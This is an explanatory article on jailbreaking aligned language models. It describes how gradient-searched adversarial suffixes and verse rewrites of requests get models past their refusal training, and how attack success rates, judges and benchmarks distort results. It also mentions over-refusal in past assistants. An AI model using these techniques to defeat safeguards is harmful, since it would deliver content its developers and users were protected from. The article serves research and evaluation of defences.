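# Universal adversarial suffixes and poetic jailbreaks: how they transfer between language models and what defends against them

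## Refusals, jailbreaks and what the attacker is assumed to know

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers first train a model on text from the internet, then train it again to answer questions helpfully and to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. Researchers in this field call a model with this second training an *aligned model*, using the word in a narrow sense. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an aligned model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

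Soon after ChatGPT's release, users began sharing jailbreaks, mostly handwritten scenarios that often involved elaborate role play. Researchers have since described two kinds that fit in a single message and need no scenario. An *adversarial suffix* is a string of text, found by computer search and usually meaningless to people, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. A *stylistic jailbreak* is a readable rewriting of the request, especially as verse, meant to change only its form. Researchers have reported successes with both on many different requests and on models from several companies.

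### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text (a short word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark), each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, the paper that made adversarial suffixes well known, write the probability of the next token as $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$, where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ tokens. The probability of a whole answer of $H$ tokens is then a product:

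$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Each token's probability depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has just produced. The opening of an answer therefore strongly affects the rest. A refusal is likely to follow an apology, but not a cheerful agreement.

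Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The model's error is measured by the loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text it should have produced. For the answer above, the loss is about 1.02, and it would be zero if the model had been certain of that answer. The *gradient* lists how fast the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The same calculation, which requires access to the weights, also works on the input. With the weights held fixed, a gradient can estimate which changes to the input tokens would make a chosen answer more probable.

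Pretraining, the first round of training, rewards a language model only for predicting the next token. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their system at OpenAI, InstructGPT, shows the basic method for closing this gap. The team hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked alternative answers from the models, and the team used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those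 of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The same recipe teaches refusal when the sample answers and rankings favour declining harmful requests. The labels can come from a model as well as from people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model at Anthropic answer harmful prompts, criticise its own answers against about ten written principles, and revise them. They trained on the revisions, then used a model's comparisons of paired answers in place of human judgements of harm. They did this partly because an earlier assistant had become evasive in general after their crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless, so developers now track over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) alongside harmful compliance. Anthropic, for example, reports both for Claude Opus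 5.

Training models to refuse is still the most common approach to safety, according to *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards constructive answers. OpenAI has partly moved away from it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and credits any safe help in the answer, so training no longer depends on guessing the user's intent. A model trained this way, such as GPT-5, may give a safe partial answer instead of refusing.

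These methods make refusal the probable response to the kinds of request that the training covered, and a jailbreak makes it improbable again. None of the methods removes what the model learned in pretraining. Zou and colleagues describe such alignment as after-the-fact "repair" of a model that can already produce the harmful content.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a testable definition of a successful jailbreak. The attacker starts with a prompt asking for something that safety training taught the model to avoid, then submits a modified version. The attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer that is on topic for the original prompt, and fails if the model refuses. Garbled or off-topic answers are classed as "unclear". Wei and colleagues did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy, so their success counts show how often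 the attack overcame refusal, but not how useful the answers would have been.

People sometimes say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, as Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, has complained. *Prompt injection* exploits the way applications are built. An email assistant, for example, joins the developer's instructions, the user's message and the text of incoming emails into one input, and the model has no separate channels for instructions and data. A command hidden in an email can then take effect as if the developer had written it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, defines prompt injection by this joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt. The user is the victim when the command arrives in somebody else's email, whereas in a jailbreak the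 user is normally the attacker. The two can overlap, since Vassilev and colleagues also describe attackers who inject a jailbreak to override an application's instructions.

An attacker can also train the refusals away. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less. Qi and colleagues call the result a jailbroken model, but their attack changes the model's weights so that a plain request is enough, whereas suffixes and poems change only the message.

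Finally, a test that includes questions the model would have answered anyway counts successes that the attack did not cause. Wei and colleagues avoided this in one of their two test sets by keeping only the 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer in plain form. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), the main study of poetic jailbreaks, did not filter its large test set this way but measured the plain requests too. About 8% of the answers to ordinary prose were unsafe, so only the rise above that level can count as an effect of verse.

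### Threat models

A threat model sets out what an attacker has and can do. Success rates from studies with different threat models are not comparable, even when the requests and target are the same.

Attackers differ first in how much access they have to the model. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker *white-box* if they have full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and *black-box* if they have minimal knowledge and in practice work from the model's answers. Gray-box attackers fall in between. For instance, some services return token probabilities along with the text, which gives an attacker more information than the text alone. Anyone can get white-box access to a model whose developer has published the weights, as Meta has done with its Llama models, while outsiders attacking GPT-5 or Claude have only the answers.

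An attacker needs white-box access to some model to make a suffix, but only black-box access to the target to use it. The 2023 search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs gradients, so Zou and colleagues ran it on small open models and then tried the resulting strings on closed chatbots whose weights they had never seen. A company that keeps its weights secret prevents attackers from running the search on its own model, but they can still try a string found on another. A poem requires no gradients, so a person or a second language model can write one without access to the target's weights.

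Black-box attackers also differ in what they are allowed to do. Wei and colleagues let theirs try variations and choose among them based on the model's responses, but not edit the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which precede the user's message) or the earlier chat history. Bisconti and colleagues set stricter limits. Their attacker knows nothing about the target and sends only one message, with no refinement after a refusal.

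That restriction to one message makes an attack *single-turn*. Multi-turn attacks unfold over a conversation. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, starts with prompts that seem benign and gradually works up to the harmful request. Suffixes and poems are both single-turn in the studies that made them known, and how well a model resists single-turn attacks is a poor guide to how well it resists multi-turn ones. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models, but did about as well as its predecessor in multi-turn tests.

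It also matters whether the target is a bare model or a product. A product may add a system prompt, filters that inspect the request or the answer, and monitoring of accounts. In the same tests of Mythos 5.1, the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. When the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 detect a request about cyberattacks, the system hands it to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of blocking it. Anthropic judges these safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. According to early company figures reported in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such handover. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls layering safeguards defence-in-depth and describes it as a way to limit the damage when any one of them fails.

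Bisconti and colleagues tested poems only on what they call raw model inference. They queried each model through its standard programming interface with the provider's default safety settings, and did not assess separate filtering systems. Their figures therefore describe how the models respond to verse, and a product built on the same model could be more or less resistant. Zou and colleagues report that a suffix also worked in the 2023 public chat interfaces of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

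### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues proposed that safety training fails in two ways, and most later discussion uses their terms.

They call one *competing objectives*. A model has been trained to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose a library trains a chatbot to do whatever readers ask, but never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. A reader asks for a full summary of every chapter. The chatbot cannot satisfy both parts of its training, and if the training to do what readers ask has the stronger effect, it names the murderer.

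The other is *mismatched generalisation*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms for which it never learned to refuse. Suppose all of the library's training against spoilers was in English. A reader asks in Welsh how a book ends. The model learned Welsh in pretraining, so it can answer, and it does because its training never linked Welsh questions to the rule. This can happen even when none of the model's aims conflict.

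*Jailbroken* tests each idea with attacks built on it and with control versions that leave out the element thought to make the attack work. On 32 harmful requests, an instruction that made GPT-4 open its answer with enthusiastic agreement succeeded 22% of the time. When the prescribed opening was a neutral greeting, the rate fell to 6%. Competing objectives would predict this difference, because the model follows a harmless-looking instruction about its first words, and a refusal is then unlikely to come after enthusiastic agreement. To test mismatched generalisation, the team wrote requests in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into unreadable-looking strings of letters and digits, and asked for encoded answers. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them and Claude v1.3 to 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input. The more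 capable models could understand more kinds of input, but their safety training had not expanded to match.

Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not fix either problem. They located the conflict of aims in the training objective itself. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, for example, also penalised the model for drifting too far from its earlier version, so safety had to be traded against earlier behaviour from the start. The models they tested have long been superseded, and the percentages don't describe current ones. The explanation has held up better, but it remains a hypothesis, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes why safeguards fail as insufficiently understood.

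Researchers usually connect suffixes with competing objectives. The GCG search looks for tokens that make the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, a target that Zou and colleagues credit to earlier work, including *Jailbroken*. The instruction about opening words had the same aim, but GCG pursues it through optimisation. A string of near-random tokens is also unlike anything one would expect in safety training, however, which points to mismatched generalisation. Vassilev and colleagues avoid choosing between the two causes by classing optimised attacks separately from manual attacks based on either one.

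Bisconti and colleagues class stylistic rewriting, including poetry, as mismatched generalisation. They argue that it moves a harmful request away from the forms the model learned to refuse, while the model can still understand the request. *Jailbroken* also lists an attack called "poems", with a success rate of 12% on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, but that attack left the harmful request in prose and asked the model to write poems on harmless subjects alongside a prose answer.

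## What "universal" and "transferable" mean, and how success is counted

The main paper on suffixes and the main paper on poems both have "universal" in their titles, but the word means something different in each. A suffix is universal if the same string works on many requests. A poem cannot be universal in that sense, because each request needs its own poem. In poetic jailbreaks, only the practice of rewriting requests as verse could be called universal.

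Success on many models is a separate matter again, which leaves four claims to keep apart:

| | Many requests | Many models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One suffix | The same string gets a model to comply with different requests | The same string works on models that the search did not use |
| One style | Requests of many kinds succeed once somebody has rewritten them in the style | Models from different developers comply with requests in the style |

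Evidence that a suffix is universal does not show that it is transferable, because it might work on almost every request to one open model and on no requests to any other model.

### Universality and transfer

Zou and colleagues looked for a suffix that would make a model agree to any request. No suffix quite does that, so researchers report universality as the share of requests on which a suffix works.

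Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, distinguish *intra-model transfer*, where a suffix made for one request works on another request to the same model, from *inter-model transfer*, where it works on a different model. Intra-model transfer is close to what Zou and colleagues call universality. Zou and colleagues aimed for it by using many requests at once in their search, whereas Ball and colleagues optimised each suffix for a single request and then checked where else it worked. Some of their suffixes failed on the request they were made for but succeeded on others.

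Inter-model transfer also has a stricter meaning. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) counts a jailbreak as transferring if success on the source model implies success on the target. Suppose a suffix works on 50 of 100 requests to the source model, and on the target it works on 20 of those 50 and 5 of the others. Its success rate on the target is 25%, but 40% of its successes transferred. Most papers on suffixes report the success rate on the target, which is what an attacker would care about, but the share of successes that transferred is better evidence of whether the two models share a weakness.

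A stylistic jailbreak reuses a procedure for rewriting requests, so the result depends on who does the rewriting. Two teams testing "poetry" test different poems, and a poem may fail simply because it is a bad one. Rewriting can also soften or blur the request, whereas adding a suffix leaves its wording intact. A judge therefore has to compare the answer with the original request, not just with the poem.

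Once poems are written, their text is fixed, so a researcher can send the same poems to many models and compare the results poem by poem. Whether a poem's successes count as transfer depends partly on how the word is defined. If the poet tested drafts on one model, that model is the source from which the attack transfers. A poem written without such testing has no source model, so "transfer" means little more than that the poem worked.

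### What an attack success rate counts

Studies of both attacks report an attack success rate (ASR). In the simplest case each request gets one attempt, and the ASR is the share of requests that receive a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula that also covers repeated attempts:

$$\text{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for at least one } t \le K\,\right]$$

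Here $n$ is the number of requests and $K$ the number of attempts allowed at each. The model's answer to attempt $t$ at request $q_i$ is $y_{it}$, which the judge $J$ scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The bracket counts as 1 when any attempt succeeds. Suppose a researcher makes five attempts at each of 100 requests, and the judge labels 40 of the 500 answers harmful, spread over 30 requests. The ASR is 30%, although only 8% of the answers were harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name misleading because the rate counts goals reached, not attacks that worked.

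The success rate depends first on which requests are counted. A search can fit a suffix to the requests it used, so success on those may overstate success on others. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 more. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, it worked on 88% of the first group and 84% of the second. On Vicuna-7B, an open model that is easier to jailbreak, the rates were 100% and 98%. These small gaps are good evidence for universality, but the evidence would be stronger if the two groups had not come from a set with many near-duplicate requests.

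The number of attempts can matter far more. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is about 60% for 90 attempts and 98% for 392. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because it comes from a published comparison. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the text-generation settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. But their method sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the one that scored as most harmful, while GCG got one answer. The two percentages measure different things, so they cannot show which attack is better.

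Repeating a request can produce a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a high *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. For 83% of the requests, the judge labelled at least one answer harmful. A jailbreak that gets 50 tries per request has to beat that 83% to show that it helps.

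An average also doesn't show how much repeated attempts will help. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of single attempts over 100 requests. If every request has a 1% chance, the ASR climbs towards 100% as the attacker keeps trying, but if one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do, it stays at 1%. To deal with this, Angell and colleagues draw ten answers to every prompt and calculate both the average of the judge's scores, which they call "strength", and the maximum, which they call "success".

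Trying several suffixes can raise the success rate, just as trying several times can. Suppose three suffixes each work on 30% of requests, and a study counts a request as a success if any of them works. If all three work on the same requests, the combined rate is still 30%. If their successes are independent, all three fail on a request with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the combined rate is 65.7%. If they never succeed on the same request, the combined rate is 90%. Zou and colleagues report that on Google's PaLM-2 their best single suffix worked on 36.1% of requests, and at least one of four worked on 66.0%. Both figures allowed eight sampled answers per request. Only the first figure measures the success of a universal suffix, while the second measures the success of an attacker who can try four, which is also a realistic threat.

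### Who decides that an answer is harmful

The simplest method is to search the answer for a list of refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if none appear. Studies can instead have a language model or paid people read the answer. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and answers. The experts agreed with one another about 95% of the time on the set's 200 jailbreak examples.

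| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless answers labelled harmful | Harmful answers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Phrase matching does so badly because an answer can avoid refusing and still give the attacker nothing. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, became interested in such answers after trying to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4, which the attackers had obtained by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The full answers turned out to be mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer refuses, and how specific and how convincing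 it is on scales from 1 to 5. It rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

If an answer does not refuse and is rated 3 for specificity and 4 for conviction, its score is (0.5 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

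Souly and colleagues then had five people label 1,361 answers to requests under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. To find out why the answers were so poor, they ran 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, an open model whose makers had trained away its refusals. Because Dolphin has no refusals to overcome, any change in its answers must come from a jailbreak's effect on the model's abilities. The jailbreaks best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless exam questions. An attack can therefore get past refusal, which Wei and colleagues counted as success, while making the model less able to help. A few of the jailbreaks still got useful answers.

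The choice of judge can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and judged the answers in three ways. Translating requests into rarely used languages ranked first under phrase matching (96.0%) and last under a model following StrongREJECT's instructions (2.7%). In one batch of 50 answers, 31 just translated the request back into English. GCG's success rate, averaged over the three models, was 66% by phrase matching, 27% by the StrongREJECT instructions and 21% by a trained classifier. Nobody has checked the StrongREJECT-based judge against human labels in that setting, so the true rate is uncertain. Still, a suffix result based on phrase matching is probably too high.

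### How judge errors distort comparisons

Even a good judge changes the rates it measures. Let $\alpha$ be the true share of harmful answers. The judge labels some harmful answers correctly (its true-positive rate, or sensitivity) and some harmless ones wrongly (its false-positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result when each request gets one attempt:

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \alpha)$$

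Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 4%, which is better than any in the table. If 5% of answers are truly harmful, the measured rate is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.95, or about 8.6%. If 40% are harmful, the measured rate is 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.60, or 40.4%. The true rate is eight times as high in the second case, but the measured rate is less than five times as high, mainly because false positives inflate the lower rate, where nearly all the answers are harmless. The difference in percentage points is distorted less, shrinking from 35 to about 32, which is a reason to compare poems with plain prose by subtracting one rate from the other instead of dividing.

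If the error rates are known, the formula can be inverted to recover the true rate, but they are seldom known for the answers being judged. A judge's measured agreement is higher on a set with many obvious cases. Chao and colleagues found 90.7% agreement between Llama-3-70B and their experts, while Ball and colleagues, who used the same model and instructions on answers to suffix attacks, found 98.65%.

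A judge can also err mostly in one direction. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, compared a model judge's verdicts on 500 answers with labels from people who had not seen those verdicts. The judge missed 3 harmful answers and labelled 43 harmless ones harmful. All 43 began with a clear refusal, then explained the danger or suggested legitimate alternatives. A judge with this bias penalises the cautious partial answers that newer safety training encourages.

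A judge's errors may also differ between attacks or models, which would distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that both give harmful answers half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The judge can still report 46% for one model and 60% for the other if it tends to miss harmful answers from the first and flag harmless ones from the second. The researchers suspect that meaningless suffixes cause a similar distortion, because they may make a model produce odd text that a judge mistakes for compliance. Comparisons between suffixes and poems could be distorted too, because the two may lead to quite different kinds of answer.

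False positives accumulate when an attack makes repeated attempts at the same request. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors would report success on about 39.5% of requests if it saw 50 harmless answers to each. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) offers evidence of a similar effect in practice. For that study, human labellers read 6,642 answers from four open models under five attacks, including GCG and Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured ASR but the lowest after correction for false positives.

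The same study found that model judges do little better than chance on hard cases, but it overreaches by concluding this about attack results in general. The labellers saw only answers that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the easy refusals. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how many harmful answers that judge missed.

Human labels also depend on how a harmful answer is defined. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not work. StrongREJECT, by contrast, aims to measure useful help. An answer with unworkable instructions could therefore count as a success under the first definition and a near-failure under the second, even if both were applied correctly.

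### The sets of requests

The requests come mostly from a few public benchmarks. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for their suffix experiments, has 520 harmful instructions and a separate list of harmful strings for a model to reproduce exactly. The instructions are repetitive, and Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask how to make a bomb. A suffix that works on one bomb-making request will probably work on most of the others, which inflates any claim to universality. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 instructions to avoid the duplicates.

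Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed *HarmBench* to offer more variety and a fixed procedure. It has 510 behaviours, of which 400 use text alone and 110 include an image, and 410 are reserved for final testing so that nobody tunes an attack or defence on them. Answers are fixed at 512 tokens because the team found that length alone could change an ASR based on phrase matching by up to 30%. One weakness is that the benchmark's classifier labelled more than a quarter of the harmless answers harmful in Chao and colleagues' test. Another is that 100 of the text behaviours ask for copyrighted material, so an overall HarmBench score combines requests for song lyrics with requests about weapons.

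JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. 55 are new, and the rest come from AdvBench, HarmBench and a related competition. It pairs each behaviour with a harmless one on the same topic, which helps identify defences that refuse everything. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the harmless behaviours are borderline, and that developers might disagree about whether to answer them. With only 100 requests, an ASR near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, even if the requests were a random sample of everything an attacker might ask.

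The fourth, AILuminate, supplied the prompts that Bisconti and colleagues turned into verse for their large test. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AILuminate* as an industry standard from MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks. It covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation and specialised advice on health, law, finance and elections. Several fine-tuned models judge the answers together, people check a small share of the verdicts, and the tested system gets one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons publishes some prompts for practice and hides the rest, which makes it harder to train a model for the test.

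Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic judging is uncertain and that the tests cover only single-turn conversations. The categories are also broad, and whether advice on law or health is hazardous depends on the circumstances, so an ASR over all 12 categories combines plain cases with debatable ones. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers of an earlier version of the benchmark had listed ways it could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers worked on fixing these for AILuminate and found many more in the process.

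Requests that aren't harmful make the measurement unreliable, however accurate the judge is. Chouldechova and colleagues examined another set of 160 "forbidden" prompts and found that models complied with between 31% and 52% of them before any attack. One prompt asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activity.

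## How a universal suffix is found by optimisation

Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023, but most of its parts were older. Since 2013, researchers had been using gradients to construct inputs that mislead image classifiers. Researchers later adapted the technique to text, at first for purposes other than jailbreaking.

### From images to text

An *adversarial example* is an input altered to cause a neural network to make a mistake. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed barely visible changes that made a network misclassify photographs. In one set, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Examples made for one network often fooled others too. Among six small classifiers of handwritten digits, error rates on images made for a different classifier ranged from 2% to 87%.

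*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that a single step could be enough. The change to the image is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $x$ is the list of pixel values, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $J$ the loss. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient shows whether a higher or lower value would increase the loss. The method moves every pixel by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in that direction. One network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

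Both of these methods compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead looked for one pattern that would work on nearly any image, which they called universal. Their patterns changed the predicted label of between 78% and 94% of test images, depending on the network. A pattern computed for one network also changed the label of more than half the images on each of five others. So seven years before Zou and colleagues' paper, attacks on image classifiers already had the two properties in its title, universality and transferability.

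Text is harder than images to attack with gradients. The gradient predicts well how a small enough change, such as making a pixel very slightly brighter, will affect the loss. But a token can only be changed by swapping it for another, and even tokens with adjacent vocabulary numbers may have nothing in common, because the numbers are only labels. A swap is therefore a large change, and the gradient's prediction of its effect may be badly wrong. An attacker can't try every string either, since a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion strings of just three tokens.

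The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and these numbers can be changed gradually. Zou and colleagues found it relatively easy to attack a model by adjusting them directly. But the adjusted numbers typically don't correspond to any real token, and public chatbots accept only text.

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a way to use gradients while keeping real characters. Their target was a classifier that sorted news articles by topic. They represented each character as a list with a 1 in the place of that character and a 0 for every other character in the alphabet, then calculated the gradient as if these entries could vary smoothly. The estimated effect of replacing character $a$ with character $b$ is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

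$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

If the gradient entry is 0.3 for the current character and 0.8 for a candidate replacement, the swap should raise the loss by about 0.5. One gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position, whereas computing the exact values would mean running the classifier once per swap. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, changing about 4% of the characters on average.

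Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted the altered text to keep its meaning. When they swapped whole words under that restriction, they could fool a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. A jailbreak suffix does not need this restriction, because it can be nonsense as long as the model answers the request. Zou and colleagues suspect that the older concern with preserving meaning is partly why nobody had found attacks like theirs sooner.

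Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the restriction. They searched for short strings that would cause a chosen error when added to any input, by minimising the average loss over batches of examples. Adding three unrelated words to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Another trigger made GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text, and it also worked on a larger version of GPT-2 than the one used in the search. The team also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found triggers by averaging the gradients of two models, then tried them on a third, whose accuracy on sentences that did follow fell from 91% to about 1% or less.

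*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search for a harmless purpose, to find out what language models had learned in pretraining. Adding a few optimised tokens to film reviews let one model, RoBERTa, classify them with 91% accuracy and no further training. Because the gradient is unreliable, AutoPrompt uses it only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on each and keeps the one that works best.

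Even so, it was unclear in mid-2023 whether such a search could break an aligned model. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried two existing text attacks on Vicuna, and neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, the team built test problems on GPT-2 for which brute force had already found a solution. The better attack solved only 11% of them, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens, so its failure on Vicuna was poor evidence that Vicuna was safe. Attacks through images succeeded every time on the image-accepting models the team tried. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would also succeed. GCG, which two of the same researchers helped to develop, confirmed this a month later.

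### The agreeing opening

A search needs a number to minimise, and Zou and colleagues give two reasons not to use the loss on a particular harmful answer. A request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker picks may be unlikely for that model. That answer would also fit only one request, so minimising its loss could not lead to a universal suffix.

They therefore target only the beginning of the answer, where the model agrees and restates the request. If the request were for a soup recipe, the target would be an opening that agrees to give a soup recipe. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the input, including the suffix, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. The loss is

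$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

and the search may change only the suffix.

A harmless opening might consist of three tokens, "Yes", a comma and "gladly", to which the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The whole opening then has probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the loss is −log 0.09, or about 2.4. The three tokens contribute 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, so the first accounts for most of the loss. A suffix that raised the first token's probability to 0.8 without changing the others would raise the opening's probability to 0.36 and lower the loss to about 1.0.

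The target opening restates the request so that the model is more likely to answer it. If the target were only a word of agreement, the search could find a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and do something else, such as tell a joke.

### The search

GCG starts from an arbitrary suffix and changes it over many steps. At each step, it uses the gradient, as HotFlip does, to estimate which token swaps might lower the loss. It then runs the model on a random selection of the promising swaps to get their exact losses, and makes the best swap. The method is called *greedy* because it takes the best option available at each step without planning ahead, and *coordinate* because it changes one position at a time.

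GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, which first picks one position in the string and then tests replacements there. GCG compares swaps across all positions, so it can choose from a wider range of swaps for the same number of exact evaluations, which use most of the compute.

So far this gives a suffix for one request to one model. To make it general, Zou and colleagues add up the losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(s) = \sum_{m} \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}_m(r_j, s)$$

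Here $s$ is the suffix, $r_j$ the $j$-th request and $\mathcal{L}_m(r_j, s)$ the loss on model $m$ for that request with the suffix attached. Each request has its own target opening. Suppose there are two requests, each with a loss of 3. One swap would lower the first loss to 1 but raise the second to 4.5, for a total of 5.5. Another would lower both to 2.5, for a total of 5. The search picks the second swap, although the first would be much better for an attacker interested only in the first request. Summing the losses therefore favours tokens that help with many requests over tokens that exploit the wording of one. Adding models to the sum also favours tokens that don't depend on the quirks of a single model.

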